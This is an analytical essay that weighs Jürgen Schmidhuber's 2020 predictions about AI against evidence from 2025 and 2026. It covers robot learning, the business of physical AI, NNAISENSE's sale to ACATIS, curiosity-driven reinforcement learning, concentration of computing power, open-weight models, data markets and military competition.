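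Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* (2025) tested how quickly such a model learns new tasks. The researchers trained it further on eight short tasks, using at most 100 demonstrations of each, which took fifteen minutes to an hour in total to record. It succeeded more than 70 percent of the time on seven of the eight. Longer and more delicate tasks, such as folding an origami fox or packing a lunch box, needed 2,000 to 5,000 demonstrations each, and specialised versions of the model succeeded at them 79 percent of the time on average.

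An hour of teaching is quick, so that part of the prediction holds up well. But the teachers in these experiments steered the robot's arms with a second, matching pair instead of standing in front of the robot and showing it what to do. The model learned from the recorded joint movements. Schmidhuber wanted to do without this direct guidance, which makes the problem much easier because the model gets the correct motor command for every moment and doesn't have to work out how to translate a human hand's motion into its own.

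There has been progress on the harder problem of teaching robots by having them watch people. In December 2025, Physical Intelligence added videos filmed by people wearing cameras to its robot training data. The robot's scores roughly doubled on tests of situations that only those videos covered. The gain appeared only in models already trained on a wide variety of robot data, so the videos supplemented guided demonstrations rather than replacing them. Talking to robots works better. Earlier that year, the company showed a robot that changed course while clearing a table when someone said "that's not trash". Schmidhuber's pupil would learn from such a correction permanently, but this robot only followed it on the spot.

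His claim that the robot would improve on its teacher also has some support. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence trained a model on its own attempts, with people stepping in to correct mistakes. On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the number of jobs it finished per hour and roughly halved its failures. One robot made espresso for thirteen hours. The 2025 experiments support the idea behind see-and-do robotics, but they did not extend to his example of assembling a smartphone. That is much harder than making espresso, because a phone's connectors tolerate errors of only a fraction of a millimetre.

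These models also owe a great deal to web data, which he thought unimportant. A version of RT-2 trained only on robot data succeeded in 9 percent of trials with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings. A version of the same size that was first trained on web data, and then on a mix of web and robot data, reached 44 percent. Schmidhuber expected robots to learn as babies do, by experimenting with the world out of curiosity. Instead, these models learned mostly passively, getting much of their information about apples and lunch boxes from pictures and captions that people had put online, and most of their skill from imitation.

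### How large is it?

The strong reading of the forecast requires physical AI to become a bigger business than the platform AI of the 2010s, and it is still far from that. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that Alphabet's "Other Bets" division, which includes Waymo, had revenue of $372 million and an operating loss of $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the division brings in about $1.5 billion a year, some of it from internet services rather than taxis. The threshold of $0.9 trillion derived from Schmidhuber's estimate of the platform business is about 600 times as much. In the same quarter, Google Cloud, which sells computing and AI models to other companies, more than doubled its revenue to $30.7 billion. The increase alone was over forty times the revenue of Other Bets. Not all Cloud revenue comes from AI, but even a small part of the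 increase would exceed the revenue from taxis.

Baidu's accounts show the same imbalance. Its AI business took in 13.2 billion yuan in the quarter, which 杨 breaks down into 8.2 billion from cloud infrastructure, 2.6 billion from applications and 2.4 billion from marketing. These add up to the total, leaving no visible share for Apollo Go.

Nvidia, which sells chips to nearly everyone in the field, had about $2.3 billion in automotive revenue in the financial year that ended in January 2026, or 1 percent of its $216 billion total. That share understates physical AI, because companies also train cars and robots on the data-centre chips that make up most of Nvidia's sales. In language models, OpenAI alone had revenue running at more than $20 billion a year by the end of 2025.

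Revenue misses some economic gains. The steam that the Japanese chemical plant saves, for example, doesn't count as anyone's AI sales. But the same is true of the time an office saves by using a chatbot, so it is hard to see how uncounted gains could close a gap of this size. Investors do expect physical AI to grow. They valued Waymo at $126 billion in February 2026, based at least as much on what they expect in the 2030s as on progress in the 2020s.

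### What became of NNAISENSE

NNAISENSE, Schmidhuber's own company, tested the forecast commercially. The Swiss start-up directory startup.ch lists partners in steel, glass, 3D printing and renewable energy. At the 2019 Hannover trade fair, NNAISENSE showed a soft, air-powered robot hand, built by the German automation company Festo, that had learned to turn an object in its fingers. Industrial companies also invested in NNAISENSE. The glassmaker Schott was one of several backers in a funding round, although Printed Electronics Now had presented it as the lead investor. capital-riesgo.es lists Samsung's venture fund as the lead investor and the Spanish energy company Repsol as another backer.

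On 2 October 2025 the German asset manager ACATIS announced, without giving a price, that it had bought all of NNAISENSE. According to ACATIS (2025), NNAISENSE will stay in Lugano and develop its "Large Investing Model" exclusively for its new owner, which manages about 10 billion euros. The model generates coherent scenarios of how markets might move, and ACATIS plans to use it in a global share fund. The method behind it comes from NNAISENSE and Alex Graves, the former student who won Schmidhuber's group its handwriting contests in 2009. NNAISENSE was founded to run factories but now forecasts prices for a fund manager. This work is much closer to the pattern recognition of the 2010s than to the active AI Schmidhuber had predicted for the 2020s.

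The sale was not a complete break, because ACATIS had already worked with NNAISENSE for more than ten years, almost since the start-up was founded. One start-up's fate is also weak evidence about a whole industry. Still, the business model may help explain why active AI has been slow to spread in industry. NNAISENSE built custom solutions, and a controller for a glass furnace is of little use in a steel mill, so much of the work must be redone for each customer, whereas a language model company can sell the same model to millions of people.

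Schmidhuber has since acknowledged that AI works well only "behind the screen" and that his company was perhaps ahead of its time. This is a fair description, but with it he concedes that his forecast got the timing wrong, and the timing distinguished the forecast from a general belief that robots would improve some day.

Schmidhuber still expects AI to move into the physical world. In September 2026 he became chief scientific adviser to Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, while keeping his other posts. In Sakana AI's *The Next Frontier* (2026), he says the future of intelligence is "not just language; it is physical AI powered by ...". A world model is a network that predicts the results of an action, so that a machine can test the action in simulation before taking it. Sakana AI hopes to use such models to plan robot deployments and supply chains without expensive trial and error. But he is also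 joining the company's laboratory for self-improving AI, and the achievements it credits to his influence are virtual. One of them, the Darwin Gödel Machine, is a coding agent that raised its score on SWE-bench from 20 to 50 percent in 2025 by rewriting its own program.

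## Who would control AI, and what it would learn from

The world models that Schmidhuber now promotes at Sakana AI also support the most political claim in his 2020 essay, that big platform companies won't dominate AI. He argues that a baby becomes intelligent without downloading anyone's user data. It makes its own data by experimenting with toys, learns to predict what its actions will do, and uses the predictions to plan. Schmidhuber says machines can learn "a bit like babies" through artificial curiosity. If so, companies that hold a lot of user data would have no decisive advantage.

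The conclusion doesn't quite follow, even if all of this is true. Babies show that a mind can learn from its own experiments, though a baby also inherits a brain that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce, and it hears people talking all day. Engineers might still build a useful machine faster in another way. A few companies could also dominate AI through something other than data, such as computing power.

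### How artificial curiosity works

In Schmidhuber's original pair of networks, a controller acts and a world model predicts the results. Training reduces the model's error, but the controller receives that error as its reward, so it learns to pick actions whose results the model can't yet predict, as Schmidhuber explains in his survey *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)* (2019). Once the model can predict those results, the reward disappears and the controller tries something else.

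Randomness breaks this design. Suppose a robot can either hit a toy drum or look at a screen. The drum's loudness is always 8. The model starts by predicting 0 and corrects half of its error after each hit, so its first four predictions are 0, 4, 6 and 7. The screen shows 0 or 10 with equal probability. If the model predicts any number p from 0 to 10, it is wrong by p half the time and by 10 − p the other half, so its average error is (p + 10 − p)/2 = 5.

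| Visit | Error on the drum | Improvement on the drum | Average error on the screen | Average improvement on the screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 0 |

A controller whose reward equals the model's error hits the drum once, for a reward of 8. A second hit would give only 4, while the screen gives 5 on average, so the controller switches to the screen and never returns to the drum, where the model's error is still 4.

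In 1991 Schmidhuber changed the reward to the fall in the model's error. The drum now gives rewards of 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, and the screen gives none on average, although a single glance at it can bring a reward by chance. The controller keeps hitting the drum until there is almost nothing left to learn and then looks for something new. According to the survey, "Both the totally predictable and the fundamentally unpredictable will get boring." A 1995 version instead rewarded the controller according to how much each observation changed the probabilities in the model's predictions. If the model already assigns equal probabilities to 0 and 10, another glance at the screen should hardly change them.

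Even the improved reward doesn't depend on whether the knowledge is useful. Curiosity can help a machine explore, but someone still has to give it a task. Without one, a curious factory robot could spend a week learning how light moves across the floor, which is learnable but of no interest to its owner.

### What AI learned from

The most capable AI systems of the 2020s began with existing data rather than experiments. Large language models since GPT-3 have learned mostly from text that people had already written, and even the best robot models got much of their knowledge from the web. This is strong evidence against the baby argument as a forecast. Downloading lots of data, the method Schmidhuber mocked, worked extremely well, though the data came more from the open web than from Facebook's private records.

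Developers have since added a training stage that is closer to what he had in mind. A model attempts a mathematics or programming problem many times, and reinforcement learning rewards the answers that a checking program accepts. The model thus produces new training data itself. In May 2025, researchers at Tsinghua University and elsewhere introduced a method called Absolute Zero, in which the model also invents the problems. It writes a small program and an input, a computer runs the program to get the correct result, and the model then tries to work out, for example, the output. The model gets no reward for inventing a problem that it always or never solves. Otherwise, the reward is 1 − s, where s is the fraction of its attempts that succeed, so a problem it solves once in four tries gets 0.75.

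This comes close to Schmidhuber's 1991 principle, although it rewards difficulty rather than improvement. The stage used no problems written by people, and it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on a set of mathematics tests from about 24 to 39 percent. But the model, one of Alibaba's Qwen series, had already trained on trillions of tokens of text and code, much of it human work. Absolute Zero made good use of the knowledge gained from that training, but it didn't show that a model could do without it.

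Google DeepMind's Dreamer, described in *Nature* in April 2025, is a purer example. It learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without any recordings of human players. Dreamer plays, trains a world model on what happens, and then practises on sequences that the world model predicts. Finding a diamond requires a long chain of steps, from cutting wood to making an iron pickaxe. Dreamer learned the whole chain from data it had generated, much as Schmidhuber's baby does. Its rewards were more conventional, because the researchers set one for each of twelve milestones on the way. It also learned in a virtual world, where failures have few consequences.

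Machines can learn from their own experiments, as Schmidhuber said, but the systems with the widest abilities learned from people first.

### User data, platforms and control

Schmidhuber was right that user data wouldn't be decisive. The text that mattered most was on the public web, where any company with enough storage could collect it. OpenAI and Anthropic had no social network, search engine or online shop to draw on when they started. By the end of October 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $81 billion a year (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). At the end of November, OpenAI's was running at about $50 billion a year (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026). Facebook's owner, Meta, has one of the world's largest stores of user data, yet in May 2026 it was still spending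 heavily to catch up, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry.

His prediction that platform companies wouldn't dominate has been less accurate. Google is one of the leading AI developers, and the platforms also own most of the hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing power, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists Amazon and Google as Anthropic's main suppliers. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing.

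Schmidhuber lists Amazon and Google among the companies that passive pattern recognition had made rich. Epoch AI notes that spending on data centres now takes up most of the largest cloud companies' operating profits. User data may therefore have helped the platforms indirectly, by earning them advertising money to spend on chips. The baby argument doesn't address this, since even a machine that learned like a baby would need computers.

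The prediction that a few companies wouldn't control AI is the hardest of the three to judge. Revenue is concentrated. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $30 billion at the start of 2026, and the latest figures add up to about $131 billion. Computing power is more spread out. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta) used less than half of the world's operating AI chips at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for 15 to 20 percent. Their share could reach about 80 percent within five years if their computing power kept growing a third faster than the world's, though Epoch AI offers this as an illustration, not a forecast.

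Open-weight models are the best evidence for Schmidhuber's forecast about who would control AI. Anyone with suitable hardware can download such a model's trained parameters and run it without asking the developer. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed models on Epoch AI's general index. The gap is wider in some areas. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can't train on questions they haven't seen.

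Even with this lag, the models are good enough for a lot of paid work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between guests and hosts. The food delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company has paid the developers, so revenue figures leave out this use and make the market look more concentrated than it is.

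This freedom still depends on a small number of companies. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American developers had no open-weight alternative that could compete on price and performance. It also described the Chinese releases as a state-backed strategy to make other countries dependent. The committee has a political interest in that interpretation, but Chinese developers do keep some models to themselves. Alibaba, for instance, offered Qwen 3.6 Plus only through an online service. Nobody can take back a model once people have downloaded it, but it would soon be out of date without successors.

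Schmidhuber's flat prediction, which he later softened to a statement of intent, was therefore too strong. A few companies build the best models and take most of the money, but they can't stop others from using models several months behind.

### Cheaper computing

Schmidhuber's motto "AI For All" also depends on computing getting ten times cheaper every five years, which means that a dollar buys about 58 percent more each year. For AI chips sold between 2023 and 2025, Epoch AI measured an increase of 49 percent a year after inflation, with an uncertainty range of 36 to 66 percent. At 49 percent a year, a dollar would buy 7.3 times as much computing after five years, instead of ten times as much.

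That is a little slower than he predicted, but his rate is within the range. The result is similar over a longer period: Nvidia's GB300 chip from 2025 offers about 37 times the performance per dollar of its P100 from 2016, while Schmidhuber's rule would give about 63 times over those nine years. This comparison uses the chips' specified peak speeds, which real programs seldom reach. Still, this is one of the essay's better forecasts.

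The best models have become more expensive to build despite cheaper chips. Developers have increased the computing power used to train them about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), and training costs have risen about 3.5-fold a year. Schmidhuber's later argument that a $500 billion data centre will quickly lose its value is reasonable for that data centre, but the leading companies will probably be using much bigger ones by then.

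He also predicted that everybody would "own" a cheap and powerful AI, which is different from renting one. Renting has become cheaper much faster than he expected. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell by a factor of five to ten each year. Chips improve by 49 percent a year, which explains only a small part of this fall, so most of it must come from elsewhere, such as more efficient models. But Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of renting a graphics chip had risen about 30 percent that year because demand was so high.

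People can own a powerful AI, but it lags behind the best ones. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models of a year earlier or less. The largest open-weight models are far too big for such a card. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each, more than forty times the memory of a 32-gigabyte gaming card. So although most people have the cheap and powerful AI that Schmidhuber promised, they don't own it. It runs in a company's data centre, and the company can change the price, the rules or the model itself.

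### Selling one's data

Schmidhuber predicted only "attempts" at creating data markets, which made his forecast easy to fulfill. Companies now sell data to each other. In early 2024, Google reportedly agreed to pay the discussion site Reddit $60 million a year for access to its users' posts, and a few months later OpenAI made a deal with the publisher News Corp reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. Reddit's users got no share of the money. An equal split among the site's roughly 73 million daily users would have given each of them only about 80 cents a year.

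Some authors have done better by suing. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action, or about $3,000 for each of some 500,000 books. That amount is a poor guide to what the data is worth, because the settlement was about pirated copies. The judge had already ruled that training a model on the books was fair use under American copyright law.

A few start-ups have tried to pay individuals directly for their data, as Schmidhuber imagined. One of them, Neon, fell well short of the efficient market he had in mind. The app paid people up to $30 a day to record their phone calls for AI training, and in September 2025 it rose to second place among free social apps in Apple's US App Store. It went offline within days, after journalists found that users could access other people's recordings.

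Schmidhuber expected patients to set the price of their own health data and sell parts of it as "micro-entrepreneurs". The European Union has taken almost the opposite approach with its European Health Data Space, a regulation that came into force in March 2025. From 2029, when most of its rules on research use apply, hospitals and other holders of health data will have to make it available to researchers who have a permit from a public body. The fees are meant to cover costs. Patients can opt out, but the regulation provides no payment for those who stay in. In the United States, the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt and in 2025 sold its business, including data on about 15 million customers, for $305 million, or about $20 per customer.

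### Weapons and human welfare

Schmidhuber also predicted that an AI arms race "seems inevitable", but that almost all AI research in the 2020s would be about making people's lives better. Some signs of military competition are easy to measure. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The House Homeland Security Committee's report on Chinese models has an annex about the Chinese military's cyberspace force and Zhipu, the company that makes GLM. The claim about beneficial research is much harder to check. Counting papers or budgets by their stated purpose wouldn't show whether "almost all" is right, because military research is often secret and much of the money goes into general models that both hospitals and armies can use.
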